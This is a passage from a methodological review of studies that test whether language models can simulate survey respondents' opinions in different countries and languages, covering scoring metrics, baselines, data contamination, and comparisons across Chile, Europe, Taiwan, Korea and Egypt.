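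Lin's concordance coefficient penalises such errors. In the form given in *Beyond the Mean* (2026), it is

ρ = 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the human and the model averages. It reaches 1 only if the two sets of averages are identical, and for the three countries it is 0.31.

Pooling questions with different scales inflates the correlation. Suppose the human averages in three countries are 5, 6 and 7 on a question with a scale from 0 to 10, and 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on one with a scale from 1 to 4. The model reverses both orders, predicting 7, 6 and 5 on the first question and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 on the second. The correlation for each question is −1, but pooling all six pairs gives +0.84, because the human and predicted averages are both higher on the longer scale. Wang found the same effect in real data, with a pooled correlation of 0.82 but a median of 0.44 across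 individual questions. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation for each question separately.

### Errors that a good score can hide

An accurate national total can hide large errors within groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In one prediction, Qi and colleagues found an error of about 3 points for American voters overall but about 14 points for one group. Li and colleagues use "structural consistency" to mean accuracy at every level, from the whole population down to subgroups such as young men in villages.

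Chance also affects every score, because even two surveys of the same population would differ somewhat. The size of that difference shows how much error is unavoidable. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 between two halves of a human sample on a scale of belief in a just world. The distance between human and synthetic answers averaged 0.19, ranging from about 0.04 to 0.36 depending on the model and settings, so a researcher who tried only one configuration could have reported an almost perfect result or a very poor one.

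In Wang's study, the correlation for a typical question changed by 0.06 between two runs of the same configuration, so a smaller difference between two prompts is weak evidence that one is better. Repeating a run does not reveal systematic errors, however. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, including those it got wrong.

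The human benchmark may be worse in some countries. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, but only eight of the datasets used representative sampling. If a survey misses poor villagers, an accurate prediction for the whole population will look wrong. More worryingly, an inaccurate prediction can look right when an online survey and a model trained on online text both leave out people who are offline. Small samples also add random error to the benchmark, which usually makes the prediction look worse. Wang dealt with this by using the same number of respondents in every country.

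### Answers the model may have seen

A model can also score well because its training text included the results, as in the Czech study. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls this contamination, which is a form of leakage. Leakage is any feature of a test that lets a model use information it should not have.

Survey results spread much like election results. Newspapers and polling organisations publish the national percentages, often with a breakdown by age or party, but individual respondents' answers are usually in data files that few web pages reproduce. Contamination, the presence of survey results in a model's training data, should therefore raise aggregate accuracy more than individual accuracy. It probably also widens the apparent gap between countries, because journalists write far more about American polls than about Bolivian ones. The model would then seem better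 at predicting American opinion only because its training data contained more American poll results, and the advantage would disappear on a new question.

Hu and colleagues argue that asking for a whole distribution of answers largely reduces this risk. Their argument is less convincing for opinion surveys than for laboratory experiments, because a published poll is itself a distribution of answers. Some test developers put a unique string of characters in their files so that AI companies can filter them out of the training text, but this filter does not remove a newspaper article about the same results. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of contamination. The safest test uses a survey whose results were published after the model's training cutoff. If none exists, researchers can ask the model for the published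 result without any personas, as the Czech team did.

### Baselines a prediction must beat

An error of 5% means little without knowing how well a simpler method would have done. The least demanding baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share. Hu and colleagues build it into their score,

S = 100 × (1 − T(h, m) / T(h, u)),

where T(h, m) is the share the model places wrongly and T(h, u) is the share a uniform guess u places wrongly. (In practice they average the denominator over a whole dataset, since it is zero when human answers are evenly split.) A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess 0. In the invented example, a uniform guess would place 20% of answers wrongly in Country A and 15% in Country B, so the model scores 75 in A and −33 in B. People in Country B would be better served by no model at all. Ten of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested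 had negative scores overall, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Łajewska and colleagues compared synthetic samples with a bell-shaped distribution of answers that did not depend on the question's content. On two of their three main surveys, the bell-shaped distribution misplaced fewer answers than any synthetic sample, but on one of those two, the synthetic samples were much better at identifying the most popular answer.

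The natural baseline for individual accuracy is the modal (most common) answer. In Ziaei's test, which used six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries, always guessing the most common answer across all countries was right for 52.6% of respondents. Guessing the most common answer in each respondent's country was right for 63.2%, more than any of the 16 models achieved, although finding that answer requires a survey of the country.

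A regression on demographics is usually harder to beat. The researcher uses real answers to estimate how opinion varies with age, education and similar traits, and then predicts the answers of other people. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, compared several methods on 14 questions from a survey of Taiwanese voters:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
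| Commonest answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Best language model | 52.1% |
| Random forest using demographics and 28 other answers | 58.3% |

The language model also received the respondents' 28 other answers, so the fairer comparison is with the random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. The forest was trained on about 960 Taiwanese respondents, while the language model was trained on none. But the language model's prompt also included the population's overall answers to each question, so it could have scored 46.6% by always choosing the most common answer.

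Two other baselines suit predictions for whole countries. The first is the last survey wave's result, which works well when opinion changes slowly but fails after a war, a scandal or the founding of a major party. Imam's comparison showed that old results for population groups can beat a specially trained model. The second is an average of neighbouring countries, which needs no earlier survey of the country itself. Wang found that it estimated national averages more accurately than the language models did.

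These baselines need different amounts of human data. In a country with regular surveys, a model has to beat last year's result and a regression. In a country where nobody has asked the question, it can only be compared with rough baselines, such as a uniform guess or results from neighbouring countries. A model can therefore be useful there with an error that would be unacceptable elsewhere, but the researcher cannot measure that error without a local survey.

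### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of an accuracy gap is the difference in error between two populations. With T as the error, the gap between Countries A and B is 15 percentage points. For more than two groups, Qi and colleagues define the error of group g as

ε_g = |m_g − h_g|,

where m_g and h_g are the model's and the survey's share for one of two candidates. They then report both the mean of these errors and the largest, max ε_g, which is the error of the worst-served group. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, uses the standard deviation of scores across groups and the largest deviation of any group from the overall score.

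The worst-group error can look larger than it is when a researcher examines many groups or groups with few people, because one is then more likely to have a large error by chance. When Qi and colleagues split racial groups by gender, they also shuffled the gender labels 1,000 times to see how large the worst error would be if gender made no difference. Claude's actual worst error exceeded this level for the 2012 and 2016 elections but not for 2020.

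Another criterion is equal accuracy, under which the model should be right equally often in every group. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) applies it with an adjustment for how predictable each population is. The paper divides the model's accuracy by that of a random forest trained on the same answers it then predicts, which estimates the highest accuracy attainable. If a model is right 60% of the time in two countries whose maximums are 65% and 90%, its relative accuracy is 0.92 in the first and 0.67 in the second. The adjustment matters for comparisons such as the paper's between Chile and the United States, but the maximum is approximate, because a forest can memorise chance features of a dataset as well as learn its real patterns.

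A model can be equally accurate for two groups but represent one much less faithfully. Suppose it is wrong about 15 of 100 people in each group. In the first group, it mistakes eight Democrats for Republicans and seven Republicans for Democrats, so its estimate of the Democratic vote share is one point too low. In the second, it mistakes 15 Republicans for Democrats, so its estimate is 15 points too high. Ziaei's most accurate model was even more accurate for Nigerians than for Americans, yet lost most of the diversity among Nigerians.

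The mean and the worst-group error can also move in opposite directions. When Qi and colleagues removed race from the personas they gave to Llama 3.1, the worst racial group's error fell from 13.6 to 12.4 points, but the average error across groups rose from 4.9 to 6.9. The small fall for the worst group could be due to chance. Whether the change made the prediction fairer depends on a value judgement about whether the worst-served group matters more than the others.

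The gap in error between two countries can narrow without the predictions improving for either. A change that raised Country A's error from 5% to 20% could eliminate its gap with Country B while leaving the predictions for Country B no more accurate. Making a model's predictions more alike across groups can also do harm, because groups hold different opinions. To judge whether a remedy helps the population with the least accurate predictions, researchers need to compare that population's error before and after the change and check that its spread ratio has not moved further from its proper value.

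## Comparing accuracy between countries

Most comparisons between countries have found that language models predict opinion more accurately in the United States and Western Europe than elsewhere. The size of the gap varies widely depending on the question, whether researchers score predictions for individuals or for totals, and how the prompt presents the answer scale.

### Chile and the United States

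Abeliuk and colleagues used two questions that appeared in surveys in both the United States and Chile. One was about the respondent's vote in a presidential election (2020 in the United States, the second round in 2021 in Chile), and the other was about their opinion on abortion. The personas included the same kinds of information in both countries, such as age, education, ideology and party. The researchers wrote the prompts in English, included five examples and asked the model to reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of people whose answer each model predicted correctly.

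| Model | US vote | Chilean vote | US abortion opinion | Chilean abortion opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 62 | 61 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| Llama 13B | 88 | 69 | 61 | 52 |
| Mistral | 84 | 54 | 59 | 45 |

Every model predicted Americans' answers more accurately than Chileans', by 19 to 30 percentage points on the vote and 9 to 14 on abortion. Chilean votes do not seem to be inherently harder to predict, since a random forest that had already been trained on the answers reached 90% accuracy in Chile and 92% in the United States.

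The random forest is a poor benchmark on abortion. Its accuracy was 70% in the United States but 97% in Chile, which is implausibly high for a contested moral question and suggests that it had memorised individual Chilean respondents. Dividing the language models' accuracy by the forest's makes them look much worse in Chile than their raw scores do. For example, GPT-4's relative accuracy is 0.87 in the United States and 0.54 in Chile, although its raw scores differ by only 9 points.

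The gap between the two countries is less clear in the overall distribution of answers. Abeliuk and colleagues also measured how closely the predicted distribution matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored slightly higher for Chile on both questions (0.86 against 0.84 on the vote, and 0.76 against 0.69 on abortion). The other three models scored higher for the United States, but in two of the six comparisons the difference was only 0.01. Abeliuk and colleagues nevertheless describe the American scores on the vote as consistently higher. The gap might therefore be almost invisible to a pollster who needs only the national result, but it would be large for a researcher who wants to know which Chileans hold which view.

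The choice of respondents may also have contributed. Removing incomplete records reduced the American sample from more than 8,000 people to 660. If those who remained followed politics more closely than those removed, their votes were probably easier to predict.

### From two countries to several continents

Comparing two countries can't show why one has the larger error, because they differ in too many ways. An early study covered six countries in the World Values Survey, but tested GPT-3.5 on only one question, whether protecting the environment should take priority over economic growth. Wang summarises the result as higher agreement between the model's answers and the survey responses in Western, English-speaking and developed countries. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the United States scored 0.24, Japan 0.02 and South Africa 0.01. Even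 the United States score is low, and six countries are too few to separate the effects of culture, wealth and language.

In 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well four language models could predict the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries. According to Wang, they too found that predictions for individuals were more accurate in Western and English-speaking countries. Ordinary regression models predicted life satisfaction better than any of the four language models. The study covered only well-being, so the gap could be different for politics or religion.

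*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten subjects, from religion to work, using the International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questionnaire to people in more than 30 countries. Its personas were unusually detailed, with more than 40 characteristics, such as occupation, religious attendance and the party the person had voted for. Even so, most models predicted only 30% to 40% of answers correctly, compared with 22% for random guessing. GPT-4o, one of the best, averaged 38.5%.

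| Continent | Religion | Social inequality | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34.4% | 29.6% | 37.4% |
| Asia | 38.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Europe | 42.5% | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| North America | 38.3% | 37.6% | 36.3% |
| South America | 34.3% | 31.8% | 33.4% |

The paper's main comparison of continents uses religion and social inequality, on which GPT-4o was about 8 points less accurate for Africans than for Europeans. Most of the models had their largest gaps between Africans and Europeans on these two subjects. The gap disappeared on social networks, meaning people's ties to friends, relatives and neighbours. Accuracy on that subject was lowest for South Americans, and on religion it was as low for them as for Africans.

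Larger models did not reliably narrow the gap. Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, comes in several sizes, including versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On religion, accuracy rose from 27.1% with the smaller version to 31.5% with the larger one for Africans, and from 38.4% to 42.0% for Europeans, so the gap shrank by less than a percentage point. On social inequality, the gap grew from 7.4 to 7.9 points.

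These figures are rough. Wang and colleagues ran most tests on 500 people per subject, an average of 13 to 20 per country, so the African scores rest on few respondents. The benchmark also has no separate baseline for each continent. If Europeans agree with one another about religion more than Africans do, their answers are easier to guess, and any prediction method would show part of the gap.

### What the name of a country contributes

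These comparisons show how accurate the models are, but not which part of a persona makes them accurate. Wang, of the London School of Economics, tested this in September 2026 by adding information to personas and removing it. The human benchmark was answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which draws a probability sample in each country. Wang used 685 respondents from each of 30 countries.

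The full persona had 20 characteristics, including age, education, income, political orientation and country. Two small open-weight models answered the questions, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). All the prompts were in English. Wang correlated each model's 30 country averages with the real ones for each question, then took the median of the 42 correlations. The results below are for Qwen, the more accurate model.

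| Information in the persona | Median correlation between countries |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 characteristics | 0.44 |
| All except country and region | 0.34 |

When the prompt gave only people's age and gender, the model could not rank the countries at all. Adding the country where they lived raised the correlation to 0.52, and the model did just as well with the country alone.

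Some of the added information made the ranking worse. When Wang added education, occupation and income to the short persona, the correlation fell, mostly because of household income. It fell even on questions about income, where the information should have been most useful. Adding political views to the short persona also lowered the correlation, although removing them from the full persona made no detectable difference.

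The full persona without the country still reached 0.34 because its other details help identify the country. The survey records education and marital status in categories that are more common in some countries than in others. A simple classifier could identify the country from such a persona 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

Wang then gave every persona the wrong country. On questions whose answer scale ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right country label, 0.40 with no label and 0.34 with the wrong label. The wrong label was worse than none, which means the model responded to the specific country named.

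However, the answers given under false country labels were hardly more accurate for the countries named in the prompts than for the respondents' real countries. The other clues in a detailed persona apparently limit the label's effect. The run with only a country in the prompt is clearer evidence of what the label can do alone.

### Why the models ranked some countries backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, the correlation was negative, meaning that the model tended to rank the countries in reverse order. The lowest correlation was −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The correlation for trust in the police was +0.82. A model is unlikely to have learned the differences between countries so accurately on one subject and in reverse on the other.

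The answer scale was the main cause. The prompts for 39 of the 42 questions gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, without explaining what the ends meant. The human respondents saw a card with the answers in words. On 13 questions, the scale ran backwards, with 1 meaning the most agreement and 5 the least. Ten of the 11 reversed rankings occurred on these questions.

Suppose the average answer is 1.5 in a tolerant country and 3.5 in a less tolerant one, on a scale where 1 means "agree strongly". A model may correctly associate the first country with tolerance but treat 5 as strong agreement. It might then answer 4 for the first country and 3 for the second, which puts the countries in the wrong order.

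If this explanation is correct, the country label should make such rankings worse, because the model would apply accurate associations in the wrong direction. Naming the ends of the scale should correct them. Wang tested both predictions by asking 22 questions with and without the country label, and with and without names for the ends of the scale.

When the answer scale showed only numbers, the label improved the ranking on questions with the expected direction and worsened it on those with the opposite direction. When the scale had words at both ends, the label improved the ranking on both kinds of question, including 8 of the 10 with the opposite direction in the main analysis. Llama showed the same pattern. For Qwen with the full persona, the median correlation on the 22 questions was 0.65 with the words and 0.32 in a run without them.

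Adding a few words about the scale therefore improved the ranking more than adding any detail about the respondent except the country. Because researchers present answer scales in different ways, two teams could use the same model, countries and questions and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can rank countries by tolerance. The problem is easy to miss in a pooled correlation, since Wang's was high despite the 11 reversed rankings.

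### Ranking countries without representing their people

The country label improved only the averages. Within countries, the median correlation between the model's answers and those of individual respondents did not exceed 0.03 for any model or prompt style Wang used. A regression on five characteristics (age, gender, education, income and political orientation) reached 0.21, so the personas contained useful information that the model did not use well.

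When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation in the model's answers within each country turned out to be random rather than a result of differences between the personas. Naming the ends of the scale helped a little, raising the median correlation on the 22 questions from 0.01 to 0.08.

The model's accuracy on a country's averages also did not predict its accuracy on individuals there. Wang correlated the model's 42 averages for each country with the real ones, and the correlation was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. For individuals, Israel scored 0.077, the highest of any country, and Switzerland scored 0.014.

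Qwen's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, and the differences it produced between countries were only about 28% as large as the real ones. So it could place Finland above Bulgaria on trust while misestimating both countries' levels of trust and the gap between them.

The average of the other countries in the same region was closer to the truth, with a typical error of 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen with the full persona. On a scale from 0 to 10, these errors are about half a point and almost two points. The regional average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. It ranked countries about as well as the model did, with a median correlation of 0.55, and adding national income per person raised this to 0.62.

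Wang concludes that the label works as a "country-level assumption", meaning that the model applies a single expectation to everyone in a country. People make similar generalizations about national character. Earlier research found that they largely agree about what a typical member of a nation is like, but that their descriptions do not match the personalities its members report. A language model could learn these stereotypes from news, travel writing and online arguments without learning how opinions vary within a country.

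Another possible explanation is that the model memorized published survey results. The experiment cannot rule this out, but if Qwen had memorized the averages well, it should have reproduced their levels or at least the distances between them, and it did neither. Reputation fits the results better, because the model might learn from it that Finns trust their police more than Bulgarians do without learning a number for either.

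Wang's results may underestimate what current models can do, because Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and the versions used were small enough to run on a single powerful chip. The best models in the study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ranked countries more accurately, though on different questions, so newer and larger models may reflect national reputations better. A higher correlation between countries does not show whether these models also distinguish better between two people from the same country.

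### Where the gap is small or absent

The evidence for a large Western advantage is mixed. In Wang's study, the average error was similar across Europe, at 16% to 22% of the scale's length, and several Western countries had some of the larger errors. The European Parliament predictions, however, were clearly worse in Eastern Europe.

One reason may be that attitudes do not depend on turnout or the party system. Another possible reason is that, as with turnout, a model that gives high answers everywhere will look accurate wherever the real answers are high. Qwen's average answer was 0.36 points too high in Finland and 1.40 too high in Bulgaria, a difference that may be due more to the levels of trust and satisfaction in the two countries than to how much the model had learned about each. All 30 countries are also in or near Europe and have good surveys, so a small gap among them is consistent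 with the larger gaps between continents.

The models predicted votes poorly in Chile, but some of the best scores in this literature also come from there. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) built personas from 1,482 Chileans interviewed in 2024 and tested the models on 16 questions. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each predicted 94% of respondents' answers correctly.

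All three had identical scores to three decimal places, which suggests that they gave everyone the same answer. If that was the commonest answer, their accuracy equals p, the share of people who gave it. Two other standard scores, precision and F1, when averaged over the possible answers and weighted by how common each is, become

precision = p², F1 = 2p² / (1 + p).

With p = 0.94, these are 0.88 and 0.91, the same values the paper reports for all three models. The same formulas reproduce the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on trust in Congress, where p is 0.893. The models' predictions seem to reflect the fact that most Chileans distrust their politicians, which could be useful, but the models did not identify the 6% who trust the parties. On the state of the economy, where opinions were more divided, the 13 models that González-Bustamante and colleagues tested were right for only 44% to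 55% of respondents.

Institutional trust was also among the best-predicted subjects in Wang's study, with correlations near 0.80 for the police, parliament and the legal system. But the model ranked countries backwards on how safe people feel walking home after dark. Journalists and researchers often write about trust in institutions, and less often about this feeling of safety. Wang suggests that models learn what is publicly known about a country better than what its residents report about themselves. This is plausible, but the safety question also had a reversed scale, so format may explain much of the difference.

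The Czech election study, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, offers better evidence that a model can contain information about groups within a smaller country. It examined which parties GPT-4o predicted would appeal to the same people. Personas likely to support SPOLU, a centre-right alliance, were also likely to support the Pirates and Mayors (a correlation of 0.76) and unlikely to support ANO, the populist party of Andrej Babiš. The models' vote shares were as accurate as those of pollsters, but they prove little because the models had learned the result.

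These links match real voter movements. A Czech panel survey found that about 370,000 people switched from the Pirates and Mayors to SPOLU late in the campaign, while almost nobody moved between the Pirates and Mayors and ANO. The model could not have produced this pattern from a national reputation, because it had to associate different kinds of Czechs with different parties. The researchers point out, however, that elections are an easy case. Czech media discuss at length how age and education relate to the vote, so a model trained on that coverage has less to infer.

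### Taiwan and South Korea

Two tests from 2026 covered rich Asian democracies with very high internet use. Neither included a Western country, so the tests show how large the errors are but not whether the errors differ from those in Western countries.

In the Taiwanese test by Ku and colleagues, the best language model was right about half the time overall, but accuracy varied greatly by subject. When asked which party would do most to improve welfare, respondents usually answered in line with their party loyalty. On this question, the language models were right 67% of the time on average, about as often as the random forest trained on Taiwanese data.

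The models correctly predicted people's answers on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China only 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest. This is the central division in Taiwanese politics and has no close Western equivalent. The 11-point scale made exact answers hard to guess, but both ends were named, so the direction should have been clear.

Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models evasive on this sensitive subject. That explanation does not fit the results well, because evasive answers would cluster near the middle, and two of the three models gave answers that were more spread out than those of the real respondents. These two models may have overestimated how polarised Taiwanese opinion is, again reflecting a reputation more than knowledge of the people.

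*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) compared about 8,000 synthetic respondents per model with a South Korean national survey of 8,693 people. The questions covered the use of digital services, such as video streaming and generative AI, and attitudes to technology. The prompts were in Korean, and the models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE, from the Korean company LG.

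The predicted share of people who used a service was off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average, but the correlation between the predicted and real shares across services was between 0.70 and 0.91. The models thus predicted fairly well which services were popular, but not how many people used them. Similarly, Qwen could rank European countries but could not predict their averages accurately.

K-EXAONE, the Korean model, was more accurate overall than Gemini, but only by about 3 points. Gemini exaggerated the differences between young and old people, while K-EXAONE tended to answer yes too often. Using a model from the country surveyed therefore does not solve the problem, and the error for a country depends partly on the model. Kim and Cho did not ask about politics, and some errors may have occurred because technology use changes quickly. Both models overestimated the use of generative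 AI, perhaps because they answered as if the survey had taken place later than it did.

### Which differences between countries matter

Countries where language models predict public opinion less accurately are often poorer, have more political parties and attract less research than the United States. Any of these differences could help explain the lower accuracy, but the evidence only partly separates their effects.

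The number of parties cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy between the United States and Chile. The Chilean run-off had two candidates, like the contest between the main American parties, but the models were still 19 to 30 points less accurate in Chile. They were also less accurate there on abortion, which is not a choice between parties. Weaker party loyalty might explain more of the gap, because many Chileans identify with no party and the persona then contains less information about their vote. But a random forest given the same information predicted Chilean votes almost as well as American ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that Chilean votes are inherently harder to predict.

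The effect of a country's wealth is harder to isolate. The lower scores for Africa and South America in SocioBench are consistent with models doing worse in poorer countries, but these continents also differ from Europe in religion, language and the amount written about them. Wang found no clear regional pattern in the errors within Europe, where incomes differ considerably. Errors were large in South Korea even though it is rich and almost entirely online, so wealth and internet access are evidently not enough for accurate predictions. No study has compared rich and poor countries that are otherwise alike.

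None of the studies separates how much researchers have written about a country from how much its own people write online, and rich countries usually have more of both. A model could learn a country's reputation from research and journalism, but it might learn how people there disagree from what they write themselves. The results on trust and elections suggest that coverage of the subject matters too, not just coverage of the country. Models predicted Chileans' distrust of parties and Czech voting well, although neither country produces much of the world's text. Journalists and academics often discuss both subjects.

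A better test would ask the same people in a much-studied country and a little-studied one two sets of questions, one on subjects with published national results and one that is new. If the accuracy gap between the countries were large on the first set and small on the new one, the models' advantage in the much-studied country would come mainly from what others had published about it. If the gap were equally large on both sets, the models would have learned something more general about how people there think. The researchers would have to name the ends of every answer scale and score predictions for individuals as well as averages, because a misread scale or a good national reputation could otherwise determine the result.

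## Testing whether language makes the difference

Language can affect a prediction through the training text or through the prompt, and the two are easy to confuse. A model trained on little Bengali has learned little from what Bengali speakers write. A researcher can ask that model about Bangladeshis in Bengali or in English. The choice may change which parts of the model's knowledge affect the answer, but it doesn't add to that knowledge.

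### How much text each language has

Many AI companies do not disclose which languages are in their training text, so researchers often use website counts as a rough guide. The table combines speaker numbers from *The most spoken languages worldwide* (Wanyoike, 2026) with website shares for February 2025 from *Languages most frequently used for web content* (Wanyoike, 2025).

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of websites |
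|---|---|---|
| English | 1,520 | 49.4% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,180 | at most 1.8% |
| Hindi | 609 | at most 1.8% |
| Spanish | 559 | 6.0% |
| Arabic | 335 | at most 1.8% |
| French | 312 | 4.4% |
| Bengali | 284 | at most 1.8% |
| Portuguese | 267 | 3.8% |

The upper limit of 1.8% is the share of Polish, which came tenth. Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali were not in the top ten, although Dutch was. English has at least ten times as many websites per speaker as Hindi.

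These counts are imprecise because they give a shop's one-page website the same weight as an encyclopedia and miss the large amount of Chinese writing inside apps. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts German at 2.0% of websites in 2022 and 6.0% in February 2026, while English fell from 63.6% to 49.6%. German's real share of the web is very unlikely to have tripled in four years, so part of the change probably comes from which sites W3Techs counts.

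Many training datasets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages. Its engineer Thom Vaughan says its language detector recognises 160 languages. Roughly 7,000 are spoken in the world. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a tally of the archive's 2026 statistics, lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. The title's speaker count is a rough estimate.

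### How language could cause errors

A shortage of native text, the simplest explanation for poor predictions, does not fully explain them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that the answers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were unusually close to those of Slovaks and Mongolians, whose languages have little text, and less close to those of people in China.

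Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens before a model processes it, could add to the problem. Developers usually build one by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rarer in the sample stay in several pieces. The same question then takes more tokens in those languages, and the model has to infer its meaning from fragments. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, name tokenization as one likely source of Western bias but do not measure its effect. None of the tests below isolates that effect either.

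A model may also have learned most of what it knows about a country from English text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that prompting a model in a language activates what it learned in that language, and that knowledge transfers poorly between languages, especially those with different scripts. If so, an Arabic prompt might draw on what Egyptians write about themselves, while an English prompt might draw on what foreigners write about Egypt. Which prompt works better would depend on how much the model has learned from each kind of text.

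Finally, a translated question may no longer mean the same thing. "Somewhat agree" can express stronger agreement in one language than in another, and a literal translation of "the government" can suggest the state as a whole instead of the current cabinet. The model would then be answering a different question, and its error would look like ignorance of the country.

### Changing only the language

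To isolate the effect of the prompt language, a researcher gives the same model the same personas and questions in two languages. The instructions, country label and answer scale must also match. Official survey translations are the best starting point, because they use the same wording as the questions the human respondents answered. For other text, a second translator who has not seen the original can translate it back, and the researcher can compare the result with the original. This catches changes in meaning but not always changes in tone.

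Even native speakers may disagree about wording. For *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of how prompt phrasing affects models in six African languages, native speakers judged whether each of 36 question templates needed revision. Two sets of reviews agreed on 29 of the 36 templates, but on only two of the six in Yoruba. Six templates are too few to show that Yoruba is especially difficult, but the disagreement shows that one reviewer's approval is weak evidence of a good translation.

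Researchers also need to count refusals and unreadable answers in each language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models to predict how people from named countries would answer World Values Survey questions. GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to 96.7% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.0%. Gemini's refusals were concentrated in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, in Russian and Hindi. If a model refuses the hardest questions in Arabic but answers them in English, its Arabic predictions will look too accurate. The fairest comparison is to score only the questions that the model answered in both languages and report the refusals separately.

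A second country makes the test more informative. Let A(c, l) be the model's accuracy for country c when the prompt is in language l. The effect of Arabic on predictions for Egypt is

G(Egypt) = A(Egypt, Arabic) − A(Egypt, English).

The researcher can calculate the same difference for the United States and subtract it:

I = G(Egypt) − G(United States).

If Arabic prompts make a model better or worse at answering surveys in general, the two differences should be similar and the value of I should be close to 0. If Arabic prompts bring out knowledge of Egypt in particular, the value of I should be positive.

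### The same people in Arabic and English

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran this test with 303 personas each from Egypt and the United States, matched on age, sex, education, social class and marital status. They asked 30 World Values Survey questions, each in four wordings. Native speakers corrected the machine translations into Arabic. The scores below are out of 100, give partial credit for near misses, and exclude questions that the matched Egyptian and American answered the same way. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

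| Model | Egypt, English prompt | Egypt, Arabic prompt | US, English prompt | US, Arabic prompt | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 | +5.3 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 | +6.8 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | −1.7 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 | −3.0 |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT predicted each country's opinions more accurately when prompted in that country's own language. Arabic prompts made Llama 2, which Meta had trained mainly on English, less accurate for both countries. They made mT0-XXL, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, more accurate for both. But its accuracy improved more for Americans, so the improvement for Egyptians is poor evidence that Arabic brought out knowledge of them. When only exact matches counted, Arabic prompts made mT0-XXL less accurate for Egyptians.

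AceGPT is a version of Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English text, so comparing the two gives some evidence of how that training affects predictions. The additional training raised the score for Egypt from 44.7 to 49.5 with Arabic prompts and lowered the score for the United States from 63.9 to 54.6 with English prompts. The text a model learns from can therefore matter more than the language of the prompt, and the gap between countries can shrink mostly because predictions get worse for the country the model used to predict best.

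Every model predicted Americans' opinions more accurately than Egyptians', in both languages. Prompting in Arabic improved accuracy for Egypt by at most 3.3 points, and GPT-3.5 was still almost 16 points more accurate for Americans when each country's prompts were in the local language. These models are old, but the design is still one of the clearest for testing whether language makes the difference.

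### Language as the only clue

Some researchers leave out the country and test whether a model infers it from the language. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest large test, reported in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey to a model from the AI company Anthropic. When the questions had no country label, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

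Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards public opinion there, but sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish had no comparable effect. Even in Russian, the answers stayed closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian. Native speakers had checked the translations, so gross translation errors are unlikely to explain this.

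Newer models show a similar pattern. Wedgwood and colleagues used 101 questions in seven languages, across 13 combinations of language and country. For each prompt, they measured how much closer the models' answers were to human answers than when the models were given a plain question in English. The largest possible distance on their scale is 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

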